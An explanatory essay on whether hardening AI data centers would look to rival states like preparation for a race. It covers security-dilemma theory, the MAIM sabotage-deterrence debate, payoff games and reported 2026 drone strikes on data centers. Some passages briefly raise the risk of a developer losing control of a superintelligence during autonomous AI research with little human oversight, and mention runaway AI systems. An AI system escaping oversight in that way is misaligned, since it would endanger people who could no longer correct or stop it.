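# The security dilemma in hardening AI compute: would rivals read protection as preparation for a race?

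## What is a security dilemma, and what does hardening AI compute mean?

A security dilemma arises when what one state does to be safer makes another state less safe, or makes it feel less safe. Scholars of international relations have used the idea since 1950 to explain how countries that want only to be left alone can still end up in arms races and wars. The same problem may now arise over artificial intelligence. States and companies have begun to protect the data centers that house advanced AI against attack, and some writers propose adding bunkers for the machines and civil defense for the population. The owner of a protected site may want only to keep it from being destroyed, but a rival government may conclude that the owner intends to win a race for AI dominance and wants to make sure that nobody can interrupt it.

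### Origins of the idea

The political scientist John Herz named the dilemma in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950). He began from anarchy, which in this literature means the absence of any authority above the groups and does not imply disorder. Groups living side by side under anarchy have to worry that others will attack, dominate or destroy them, so each acquires more power to escape the power of others. The others then feel less secure and prepare for the worst. Since no group ever feels entirely safe, the cycle continues. Herz thought this pattern was as old as human society and saw the standoff between two atomic powers as its extreme form.

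The British historian Herbert Butterfield arrived at a very similar idea at about the same time. His 1950 essay *The Tragic Element in Modern International Conflict* argued that the tragedy comes from the situation itself, because two governments that both lean toward peace can misread each other badly enough to fight, without special wickedness on either side. According to *To Put Oneself into the other Fellow's Place* (2008), an article on Herz and the nuclear age, Butterfield argued in his 1951 book *History and Human Relations* that leaders and diplomats could not overcome their mutual suspicion.

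The American political scientist Robert Jervis was less fatalistic, because he thought the dilemma was stronger in some circumstances than in others. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, Jervis (1978) compared states with householders, who can put bars on their windows or move to a safer neighborhood without giving anyone but criminals reason to mind. States seldom have such harmless options. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid the coasts and cut off the trade of any other maritime country. The British often overlooked this threat, which was clear to the Germans.

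Jervis also explained why governments are slow to notice that their defenses alarm others. At the Senate's 1949 hearings on the North Atlantic Treaty, Secretary of State Dean Acheson agreed with a senator that only a country planning aggression had cause to fear the treaty. A government that reasons this way assumes others know its intentions are peaceful, so it takes any objection as proof of hostility. American officials could easily make the same mistake if Beijing protested against a bunker for AI chips, as could Chinese officials if Washington protested against one.

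### Offense, defense and telling them apart

Jervis argued that two variables decide how severe the security dilemma is. The first is the offense-defense balance. Offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to hold one's own. Jervis split this balance into questions of spending and timing. If a dollar of defense offsets more than a dollar of offense, each side can answer the other's buildup with a smaller one, and the arms race settles down. If the side that strikes first gains a large advantage, a crisis can turn into a war that neither side wanted.

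The other variable is distinguishability, or how well an observer can tell defensive measures from offensive ones. Fixed fortifications are the clearest case, since a fort cannot occupy anyone else's land. Anti-aircraft missiles also look defensive, but Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defenses covering the battlefield. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the world wars, thought the distinction hopeless because a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at." Jervis disagreed, since many cases fall clearly on one side even if the boundary is blurred. Where observers can tell the difference, peaceful states can recognize one another, and an aggressor reveals itself by the weapons it has to buy.

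Jervis combined the two variables into four situations, each shown here with a military example.

| | Offense has the advantage | Defense has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Offensive and defensive postures look alike** | Doubly dangerous. Example: Europe before 1914, as its leaders understood their weapons | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often find compatible policies. Example: fortifications backed by armies and mobile guns |
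| **Offensive and defensive postures look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible. Example (hypothetical): both sides rely on missile submarines that the other can hunt down | Doubly stable. Example: both sides rely on missile submarines that the other cannot find |

Leaders' beliefs about their weapons can drive states toward war even when the weapons favor the defender. European governments in 1914 expected a short war that the attacker would win, but trenches and machine guns gave the defender an overwhelming advantage. Jervis argued that if those governments had understood the technology they already had, they would have been in the safest of the four situations.

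AI leaves a lot of room for such beliefs. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that nobody can count AI the way inspectors count planes or missiles, and that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong. They expect governments to reach different conclusions about how AI affects the balance of power.

### Frightened states and expansionist ones

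How a government should respond to a rival depends on whether the rival is a security seeker, which wants only to be safe, or an expansionist state, which wants to dominate others even when it is safe. Jervis calls a security seeker a "status-quo power".

Suppose both sides want only security. One arms out of caution, the other gets scared and arms in response, and the first takes that response as evidence of hostility. Each firm response makes matters worse, and the two become enemies even though their goals were compatible. Jervis called this the spiral model. *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, Charles Glaser's 1990s reexamination of the theory, describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. Under the spiral model, the sensible policy is restraint and some effort to reassure the other side.

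The deterrence model assumes instead that the rival is expansionist and will take restraint for weakness and push further, so the sensible policy is to be visibly strong. Each policy does harm when applied to the wrong kind of state. Jervis thought that France's high demands for security in the 1920s may have fed needless hostility with Germany. Britain made the reverse error in the 1930s. British leaders treated Hitler as a man with limited and legitimate grievances, partly because they believed that the First World War had been an avoidable blunder. Their policy would have suited a frightened Germany, but Jervis concludes that it "helped destroy Europe."

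Protective measures do not show whether a state is aggressive, because aggressive and defensive states both want them. An aggressor may fortify one border to attack across another, or as insurance in case a war goes badly. Hitler built a line of forts, as the French did, but his were part of a plan for expansion even though they could not move. Churchill recorded a remark by the German foreign minister in 1936 that once fortifications kept France out of German territory, the countries of Central Europe would feel very differently about their foreign policies. A rival may similarly worry that an AI bunker will hold off interference while its owner does something else.

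### How nuclear weapons changed the meaning of defense

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. When both sides have it, neither can gain by attacking, because the attacker would also be destroyed. This condition is called mutual assured destruction (MAD). It requires each side's missiles to survive an attack and each side's cities to remain exposed.

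Counterintuitively, Jervis classed hardening missile sites as purely defensive and defending cities as predominantly offensive. Hardened missiles can wait out an attack, and hardening them does not make a first strike easier. But a state whose cities were safe from retaliation could change the status quo by using its missiles or threatening to. By the same reasoning, some American analysts around 1960 argued that the United States would be better off if the Soviet Union hardened its missiles, since a less vulnerable rival would have less reason to fire early. Jervis cautioned that making a rival less vulnerable also reduces one's power to coerce it, and that the rival might use its new protection as a shield for hostile acts.

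It is not obvious whether an AI data center is more like a missile in a silo or a city under a shield, partly because of what the building contains.

### What there is to protect

AI compute is the chips, power and buildings that developers use to train and run AI models. A developer trains a model by feeding it enormous amounts of data and slightly adjusting a very large set of numbers, called weights, after each batch. Anyone who has the finished weights, the accompanying software and enough suitable chips can run the model. Weights are files, so copying them costs very little compared with producing them.

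A frontier training cluster is the large group of linked chips on which a developer trains its most capable models. Developers have concentrated this work in a few large sites because the chips have to exchange results constantly. Each chip handles part of the calculation, and the run can't proceed until the chips have exchanged their results, so one slow connection can leave thousands of expensive processors idle. It is easiest to put the chips close together, join them with very fast links and find a site with enough electricity for all of them. Developers can split a run between distant sites connected by fiber, but this takes more engineering and can slow the run. Running a finished model depends much less on having the chips in one place, because many copies can work independently in many places.

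Training runs last for weeks or months, and hardware fails along the way, so the software regularly saves copies, usually called checkpoints, of the weights and the other information it needs to resume. If an attack destroyed the cluster but a recent checkpoint survived elsewhere, the developer would lose only the work done since that checkpoint, provided it could find enough chips to continue. Protecting the building therefore requires different measures from protecting the model.

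Rivals would fear this mainly because AI might become more than another useful industry. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, an influential attempt to write a national security doctrine for AI, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. (Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then the head of the data company Scale AI.) They argue that a state with sole possession of superintelligence might gain an advantage so decisive that even nuclear-armed rivals could not resist. They call this a "strategic monopoly" and distinguish it from a lesser advantage that would let a state subdue its adversaries without upsetting nuclear deterrence. A missile defense that could stop every retaliating warhead would provide the greater advantage. Sensors that revealed the position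 of every submarine might too, since either would remove the second-strike capability on which MAD depends.

They worry most that such a lead could come from intelligence recursion, which is fully autonomous AI research in which AI systems build their successors. As an illustration, they imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class AI research at 100 times human speed. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would fit into a year, and an initial lead of a few months could become impossible to close.

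All of this remains conjecture. Rendall and colleagues, who take the danger seriously, note that superintelligence is only a theoretical possibility. They also cite political scientist James Fearon's argument that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways even a superintelligence would struggle to defeat. Others expect espionage to erase any lead quickly. The security dilemma can still operate because, as Rendall and colleagues observe, even unjustified fears of a first strike can make states quick to attack in a crisis. States have also launched preventive attacks in the past, striking a rival for fear that it would be stronger later.

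A large training site would be an inviting target. Hendrycks and colleagues write that satellites could easily observe a hypothetical American superintelligence project in the desert, and that it would be vulnerable to attack. They think this vulnerability can keep the peace. In their theory of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), states will sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and the threat of sabotage can deter such bids.

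### Three kinds of protection

Hardening means making a facility able to survive attack, by burying it, reinforcing its structures, adding air defense or spare capacity, or dispersing it. The textbook examples of the security dilemma, such as those in the Quincy Institute's *Does Anyone Still Understand the ‘Security Dilemma’?* (2022), are arms purchases, military alerts and new alliances. The steps that protect AI are less obviously military, and they fall into three groups that a rival might interpret quite differently.

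Hardened data centers keep chips working under attack. A rival has little reason to object to a thicker roof over chips that run hospital software or a bank's customer service. But the same roof over a frontier training cluster also shields whatever the owner is training, and an outside observer may be unable to tell what the chips are used for.

Sheltered copies of model weights preserve a model if the data center that made it is lost, but the model cannot run until someone loads a copy onto chips. The owner may want the copies as ordinary insurance, much as a company backs up its accounts, or to resume an interrupted race where it stopped.

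AI civil defense covers measures that help a population and its infrastructure withstand AI-enabled attacks or AI accidents, such as faster repair of software flaws in power grids and water plants, or preparations against engineered diseases. Terrorists and runaway AI systems are reason enough to want these measures. But a state that planned to use AI against others would also want its own people to survive retaliation, and city defenses raise the same suspicion under mutual assured destruction (MAD).

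In all three cases, a rival sees the protection and has to guess whether the owner is a security seeker guarding what it has or an expansionist state preparing for a race that it does not intend to let anyone stop.

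## Why would a rival fear a data center it cannot disable?

While a frontier training cluster is vulnerable, other governments know they could interrupt its owner's work if that work threatened them. Once the owner hardens the cluster, those governments have to rely on the owner's good intentions. MAIM, the deterrence theory that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed in March 2025, rests on this difference, and much of the debate about protecting AI sites from rival states has grown out of that theory.

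### How exposure is supposed to keep the peace

The argument begins with survival. Rivals that feared a decisive advantage would have little reason to trust promises to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the theory, write that Russia would take no comfort from American assurances. (Adam Khoja is Hendrycks's colleague at the Center for AI Safety.) The policy researcher Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, explains why such promises are hard to believe. Governments keep their word partly because other states can put pressure on them, and that pressure would not work on a state that nobody could resist. (ASI is short for artificial superintelligence.)

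Rivals can interfere with the project before this happens, through cyberattacks, covert sabotage or, in the extreme case, military force. Hendrycks and Khoja thought in 2025 that AI was badly exposed to all of these, because developers needed billions of dollars' worth of chips in sites too large and hot to put underground easily. They also thought that security at most companies was lax and that the best hardware came through fragile supply chains. States have sabotaged each other's strategic projects before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic program and the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear program.

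A government may slow down or negotiate if it expects rivals to wreck its attempt at intelligence recursion, and MAIM is supposed to provide this restraint. Unlike mutual assured destruction, which relies on retaliation, MAIM has rivals step in before the project succeeds. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this with American efforts to hold back Iran's nuclear program. They do not expect the arrangement to last forever, but they hope it will delay a dangerous race for some years, until states can agree on limits and check that others keep them.

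Hardening undermines this arrangement. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, stability requires each side to be able to see enough of the other's activity and to sabotage it. Reinforced structures and air defenses make sabotage harder, and burying a site may also make it harder to observe. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang therefore want states to leave their AI projects exposed, and they claim that even rumors of fortification can spark fear. A large bunker takes years to build, and a rival that waits until it is finished has lost its chance to interfere, so a rumor can cause alarm while there is still time to act.

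Partial protection can also make a confrontation more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favors cooperation over competition, considers a future in which AI projects are very resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches humans across most tasks.) Deterrence would then depend on threats of missile attack alone, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government that could have sent a warning by disrupting a training run would have to choose between launching missiles and doing nothing.

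### Does hardening prove hostile intent?

Hendrycks and Khoja also treat hardening as evidence of the owner's intentions. They imagine a government that pursues superintelligence at all costs. Its rivals announce which activities they find intolerable, then sabotage its project with increasing severity to show that they mean it. If the government responds by hardening the project and ignoring demands for transparency and negotiation, Hendrycks and Khoja write, other states will have "ample confirmation of the rival's belligerent intentions" and can justifiably consider what to do next.

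This inference is unreliable because a frightened government that wanted only security would behave in much the same way. In this scenario, other states have already sabotaged its facilities and threatened worse before it hardens them. Under Jervis's spiral model, its rivals would then mistake a response to their own actions for proof of aggression.

How strongly hardening suggests hostility depends on how often a peaceful state would do it. Suppose a government thinks there is a 30% chance that its rival is expansionist, and that an expansionist rival would harden its data centers 95% of the time. If a peaceful rival would harden only 10% of the time, seeing the rival harden should raise the government's estimate from 30% to about 80%. But if a peaceful rival under threat would harden 80% of the time, the estimate should rise only to about 34%. Sabotage gives every kind of state more reason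 to harden, so the sabotage that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend makes hardening weaker evidence of hostility.

Their scenario also includes a refusal to be transparent, but even peaceful states have reasons to turn inspectors away. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024), a paper on why a race to superintelligence would defeat its own purpose, cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare mainly because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance can also reveal secrets that an enemy could use. A government that had just suffered several attacks would worry more than most about revealing such secrets.

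Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reason to object to hardening. They fear that a developer could lose control of a superintelligence, especially during an intelligence recursion, when there would be very little human oversight. If they are right, even the owner's allies should worry about a project that nobody outside could interrupt, because a peaceful owner could still build something that endangered them.

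### Would the threat of sabotage work?

Some critics doubt the threat of sabotage would restrain anyone. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* compares MAIM with the conditions that made nuclear deterrence effective. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, the victim can see it coming, and enough of the victim's weapons are likely to survive and get through in retaliation. AI progress is gradual, so a government may never find an obvious moment to act, and it may misjudge how far its rival has got. It also can't be sure sabotage would achieve much, since the owner might rebuild a damaged data center or move the training run elsewhere. The attempt could also start a war, since the American nuclear policy of 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack.

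Wildeford and Delaney conclude that the United States does not have to accept MAIM and could instead harden its AI development, commit to massive retaliation and make its progress hard for enemies to judge. Hardening is a form of deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. Deterrence by denial is legitimate on its own. But Wildeford and Delaney add that their strategy "retains the option of decisive US victory", which is what a rival would fear. They admit that the strategy is risky, though they do not think it is obviously riskier than MAIM without agreed red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage if crossed.

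Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are judging MAIM by the wrong standard. It relies on disrupting a project rather than retaliating, so it can work even if nobody learns who caused the disruption. They also think deterrence can work despite vague red lines. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems eager to test that threshold. These replies address attribution and red lines, but not the doubt about effectiveness. A threat to disrupt a project still requires a reasonable chance of success, and every layer of protection reduces that chance.

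One defender of MAIM, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, accepted that a state could escape it by hardening and dispersing its chips, concealing its progress, or threatening all-out retaliation for any sabotage. The commenter called the last option "effective hardening" because a threat can protect a building as well as concrete can. In this account, a state that wanted to preserve mutual vulnerability could threaten to sabotage any large underground data center a rival tried to build, and governments might eventually treat attempts to escape as an act of war.

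Soon after the theory appeared, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the policy institute RAND objected in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that its threat of sabotage was unilateral and coercive. They also pointed out that the threat might not deter even a government that believed it. A government that gives in loses its AI program, and one that defies the threat and is sabotaged loses its program too. If the losses are about the same, it may as well gamble that the sabotage will fail. Hardening makes the sabotage more likely to fail, so a rival has some reason to see it as preparation for defiance.

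Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a bid for total dominance is the coercive act and that sabotage in response is self-defense. They add that threats can be useful even if the other state keeps going, because threats tied to particular activities could push it toward less dangerous methods. It would also have to spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research. Rehman and colleagues also worry that a state might attack because of poor intelligence about its rival's progress. Hendrycks and Khoja think any race to superintelligence would create this danger, with or without MAIM. They are probably right about where the danger comes from, but governments that had prepared to sabotage one another might act more quickly on a mistaken report.

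Sabotage works only if rivals detect dangerous progress early enough to stop it. Hendrycks and colleagues propose intelligence recursion as the red line, but in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), David Abecassis thinks a recursion might produce superintelligence within days or weeks, which would leave no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years, and that states could agree on an earlier red line if recursion turned out to be too late. If Abecassis is right about the speed, an exposed cluster would be almost as frightening as a hardened one once a recursion had begun. Rivals would have to rely on earlier and vaguer signs, and construction work at a training site is one of the easiest to see.

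Delaney later tried to quantify the dispute. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect near-total loss of power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If it did expect this, he thinks there is a 60% chance that China would sabotage American AI development enough to delay it by at least six months. He gives a 60% chance that the United States would then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three happen. The estimates are one researcher's judgments, and they are not fully independent, since China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to fight back. Still, they suggest that someone can take the theory seriously and think it will probably not describe what happens.

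Delaney also sorts policies by what their supporters want. People who favor MAIM over an American race might put data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people, and stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could see in. People who prefer that the United States race ahead might harden data centers in advance and invest in training spread over many sites. A rival reading this list would see hardening grouped with racing. But Delaney puts efforts to reassure China in the same group, so he does not think a state that hardens must give up on calming its rival's fears.

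### The case for preventive attack

A rival that expects to lose its ability to interfere with a data center may launch a preventive attack while it still can. Hardening gives the rival until the end of construction to act. A bunker can take years to build, and the site may be more vulnerable during that time than at any point afterward.

Karl Mueller, a coauthor of the RAND objection to MAIM, writes in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that the race for advanced AI can lead to war only if leaders have a motive to use force and decide that force is better than leaving things alone. Japan attacked the United States in 1941 partly because its leaders found the alternative intolerable. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive loss in the AI race might feel the same way.

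He does not think an attack is inevitable. Chinese leaders might be content to let American companies lead, then copy or steal what they produce and put it to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AI system that belonged to a private company. Anyone thinking of crippling the American AI industry by force would also have to consider the American nuclear arsenal.

Mueller, citing work on preventive attack by the RAND researchers Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, notes that a state that already had advanced AI might also attack its competitors to preserve its lead. A state that had fallen behind would then have good reason to harden its data centers. Even if its leaders were planning only to survive, the leading state might see the construction as an attempt to catch up without interference.

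A government that hardened its data centers would alarm its rivals more if it also shut out foreign spies. Katzke and Futerman argue that the leader in a race may lose its lead if spies can steal its research, but that stopping them would take away rivals' easiest way of keeping up and make military intervention more attractive. Hendrycks and Khoja similarly argue that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it could no longer hope to disrupt its rivals' projects or steal their best models.

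Katzke and Futerman mention a war game in which states losing a race to transformative AI regularly turned to direct military conflict. They also identify three conditions under which a race might avoid a serious risk of war. Rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but they think this would remove the reason to race, since a racer's main fear is that its rivals will get there first. The leader might keep its progress secret, which is unlikely because large projects are hard to hide. Or rivals might believe they could still win, which requires a contest so close that nobody has time for safety.

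Mueller advises reducing the vulnerabilities that might tempt an attacker. He considers active defenses, concealment, hardening and spare capacity, all of which make an attack less likely to succeed. The owner has to pay for them in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever remains unprotected. But Mueller thinks most of these measures would give the owner little offensive power, so rivals would have less cause for alarm than if the owner had bought weapons.

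Mueller lists deliberate vulnerability among the ways to reassure a rival, but he is skeptical of it. Vulnerability reassures other states only if they believe they could punish misbehavior severely enough to deter it. The American AI industry is large, has many duplicate facilities and belongs mostly to private companies, so leaving it convincingly exposed would be physically and politically difficult. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot get the full benefits of protection and vulnerability at the same time.

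Other RAND researchers have since developed the case for protection. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. They draw on changes that stabilized the Cold War nuclear rivalry and want resilience to discourage conflict without interrupting American progress. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances as an alternative to threats of preventive war.

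The disagreement with Hendrycks and his coauthors depends a lot on what the rival wants. Protection should discourage a rival looking for an easy chance to set back a competitor. But it should frighten a rival that mainly wants to know it could stop a bid for dominance, and a strategy that preserves American progress may do little to reassure that rival.

### Would superintelligence cancel nuclear deterrence?

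The fear is much stronger if superintelligence could protect its owner from nuclear retaliation. James Fearon argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that it probably could not. He uses the term "AGI" broadly enough to include superintelligence.

Fearon says that a state could escape retaliation only by destroying all of its enemy's nuclear weapons in a first strike or by building a near-perfect defense against them. A first strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and buried stockpiles at almost the same time. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. Fearon doubts that even an extremely capable AI could reliably estimate the chances of success. The enemy could also add decoys, randomize its movements or disconnect its command systems from outside networks. He thinks a perfect missile shield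 would be even harder to achieve, because opponents could design around it or deliver weapons by other means.

Fearon uses North Korea to show how much nuclear weapons still matter. Its economy is tiny compared with that of the United States, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. He compares a conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state that cares more about its survival can outbid a stronger one. AI might give its owner much greater wealth and better conventional weapons without changing this.

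If Fearon is right, a hardened cluster could protect a valuable economic and technological lead, but not the means to conquer a nuclear power. He concludes that the fear of being second does not justify intensive arms racing or preemptive attacks. He also criticizes arguments that assume AI could do anything the laws of physics permit. He calls this "Calvinball", after a comic-strip game whose players make up the rules as they go along. On that assumption, no precaution could be adequate.

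Hendrycks and Khoja put less weight on any single weapon. They think a state with far more capable AI could invent and deploy new military technology faster than its rivals could respond. They also write that governments cannot base their security on the hope that AI companies are wrong about fully automated research. Fearon agrees that AI could make a first strike more likely to succeed against forces that stayed as they are now. But he expects the threatened state to adapt, and he warns that the resulting arms race would have its own dangers.

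Fearon gives the more detailed account of what would be physically required, but governments may not act on it. Mueller argues that leaders' beliefs about AI matter more for peace than AI's capabilities. Delaney's estimates fit this. He doubts that superintelligence would be decisive, citing nuclear deterrence, but still thinks it more likely than not that China would expect to lose nearly all its power. A rival could fear a protected data center for years before anyone learned whether the fear was justified.

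### Staying exposed as a game

A simple game shows how such fears could lead two states to harden even if both would rather not. States A and B each choose whether to stay exposed or harden. The payoffs are invented, and higher numbers are better.

| | B stays exposed | B hardens |
|---|---|---|
| **A stays exposed** | A gets 4, B gets 4 | A gets 1, B gets 3 |
| **A hardens** | A gets 3, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

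If both states leave their data centers exposed, each can stop the other's bid for dominance and neither pays for bunkers. If both harden, each has paid for protection and can no longer stop the other. A state that hardens alone is safe from sabotage but has spent money and alarmed its rival. The state that stays exposed alone is worst off, because its rival can sabotage its work and it cannot sabotage the rival's in return.

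If A is sure that B will stay exposed, A gets 4 by staying exposed and 3 by hardening, so it stays exposed. If A is sure that B will harden, A gets 1 by staying exposed and 2 by hardening, so it hardens. B faces the same choices. The game has two equilibria, which are outcomes that neither state can improve on by changing its own choice alone. Both states prefer the one in which they stay exposed, but once both have hardened, neither wants to be the first to go back.

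In practice, A has to guess. Let *p* be the probability that B stays exposed. A can then expect these payoffs:

- Staying exposed: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*
- Hardening: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

The two are equal when *p* is 50%, and staying exposed is worth more above that, so a rumor can change A's choice by pushing its estimate below 50%. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will stay exposed. Staying exposed is then worth 2.8 and hardening 2.6, so A leaves its data centers as they are. Then A hears that B may be planning a bunker, and its estimate drops to 40%. Staying exposed is now worth 2.2 and hardening 2.4, so A starts building. B may have had no such plan, but it can now see construction in A's territory and has to make the same calculation.

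Now suppose that hardening alone is worth 5 instead of 3, perhaps because a state that is safe from sabotage can finish its race and gain a decisive advantage. If B stays exposed, A gets 5 by hardening and 4 by staying exposed. If B hardens, A still gets 2 by hardening and 1 by staying exposed. Hardening is better by one point whatever B does, so A hardens even if it trusts B to stay exposed. The same is true for B, so both harden and get 2 each, although both would have preferred to stay exposed and get 4 each.

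Katzke and Futerman use this distinction to challenge the idea that a race to superintelligence is inevitable. If hardening alone has a payoff of 5, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. If the payoff is 3, it is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In Katzke and Futerman's game, states choose whether to race, and they think superintelligence presents a trust dilemma. A race could bring war or loss of control, and even a winner might end up with a few people holding unchecked power at home, so a state that understood these risks would not want to race alone.

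Cooperation looks easier with their own numbers. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each side, and a mutual race is worth 1. If racing alone is worth 2 and being left behind is worth 0, as their description of the game requires, restraint is the better choice whenever the rival is more than one-ninth likely to hold back too. They conclude that inspections could support an agreement even if they were far from perfect.

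A state can race without wanting to. Suppose the United States is close to superintelligence and sees a 10% risk of losing control if it goes ahead. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which it considers as bad as losing control. It will go ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. If inspections or other assurances lowered its estimate for China to 5%, it would do better to stop.

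The conclusion depends on the kind of states involved. Katzke and Futerman assume that governments care most about their own survival, which makes them security seekers. An expansionist state would probably value a protected lead at 5, and so might a security seeker that thought only a decisive advantage could keep it safe. Even if A values a protected lead at only 3.5, it needs to be at least two-thirds sure that B will stay exposed before staying exposed itself makes sense. At 3.75 it needs to be 80% sure, and at 4 it needs to be certain. So a state that wants only security can still harden if it values a protected lead a little too highly or is a little too unsure of its rival.

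In a trust dilemma, inspectors may be able to prevent hardening just by showing each side that the other has left its data centers vulnerable. A state in a prisoner's dilemma would harden its data centers even if it were certain that its rival had not, so a ban on fortification would need penalties large enough to cancel the gain from cheating.

Fearon's argument would change the game in another way. If nuclear weapons still protect a state whose AI projects are exposed, being the only exposed state is less dangerous. Suppose its payoff is 2.5 instead of 1, and the payoff for hardening alone is still 3. If B stays exposed, A gets 4 by staying exposed and 3 by hardening. If B hardens, A gets 2.5 by staying exposed and 2 by hardening. Neither state then has any reason to harden in response to the other.

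## Who is protecting AI data centers now, and how have rivals read it?

In the game above, a state hardens because it fears that a rival will sabotage its bid for superintelligence. The governments that began protecting data centers in 2026 did so because drones were hitting them, in two wars that had little to do with superintelligence. The reactions to their plans are some evidence of how adversaries interpret such protection, although most of the countries involved are not close to building the most capable AI.

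### Strikes on data centers in two wars

The war between Iran and the United States and Israel began in February 2026. Iran answered American and Israeli airstrikes by firing missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March its drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged a third in Bahrain. According to *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, an October 2026 Council on Foreign Relations article by Connor Martin, the strikes damaged the buildings, disrupted their power and set off fire-suppression systems, whose water did further harm. In September AWS concluded that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites. Most customers had resumed work in other regions by restoring backups or copying whatever data they could still reach.

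Iran threatened many more sites. In early March the Tasnim news agency, which has ties to Iran's Revolutionary Guards, published a list of 29 offices, data centers and research centers in Qatar, Israel, the UAE and Bahrain. Seven American companies owned them, according to *Mục tiêu 'đắt giá' trong chiến trận thời AI*, a survey of the attacks in the Vietnamese newspaper Thanh Niên. In April Iran's armed forces released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a $30 billion computing cluster that the Emirati firm G42 is building near Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle and other partners. The video showed a map of the supposed site with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." In July Iran announced new attacks on Amazon's facilities in Bahrain, and satellite images confirmed damage at two of them. Iran reportedly lost a data center too, when a strike in March hit one in Tehran that served the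 state-owned bank Sepah.

Tehran justified the strikes on AWS by claiming that the United States had used the company's technology to attack Iran. Thanh Niên, drawing on work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), an American think tank, gives other reasons why data centers are attractive targets. A drone that costs tens of thousands of dollars can badly damage a facility worth billions. Such strikes seldom kill many people, so they draw less condemnation, and the largest sites usually have no air defenses.

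The Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that Russia hit six Ukrainian data centers, and that Ukraine retaliated between October 8 and 18 with drone strikes on three data centers belonging to the internet company Yandex, one that the bank Sberbank was building and one belonging to the social media company VK. A later attack hit facilities of the Federal Tax Service, according to *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) in The Insider, an independent Russian news site. Russians had trouble sending email, making payments and navigating the streets, and some diabetes patients lost access to their glucose-monitoring apps.

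It is less clear how much the strikes hurt Russian AI. Two of the Yandex sites handled AI work as well as cloud services. Martin, at the Council on Foreign Relations, expected a setback because Yandex's three supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, which Russia cannot easily replace. But Yandex says, in UA.News' *Russia plans to bury data centers underground*, that the strikes did not damage the supercomputers and that it moved all three to new sites. Yandex has a reason to play down its losses, though it would have had little reason to move wrecked machines. Martin expected minimal effect on the global AI race in any case, since a university close to the Kremlin puts Russia as much as three to five years behind the United States and China.

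Defenders of MAIM argued in 2025 that states were capable of attacking each other's data centers. By October 2026 Ukraine had done this to Russia, a nuclear-armed country. This is weak evidence about what Washington or Beijing would do in peacetime, because Ukraine and Russia were already fighting a full-scale war and a strike on a data center added little risk for either side.

The strikes are mixed evidence on whether sabotage would work. Delaney's estimate of Chinese sabotage, described earlier, counted only attacks that delayed American AI development by at least six months. AWS's services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September, six months after the first strikes, and The Insider reported that replacing the damaged equipment at Yandex's sites could take months. So a few cheap drones can put a site out of action for about six months, the minimum delay Delaney counted. But many AWS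 customers moved their work elsewhere, and a developer with saved checkpoints and enough spare chips could do the same with a training run.

### The Emirati and Russian plans

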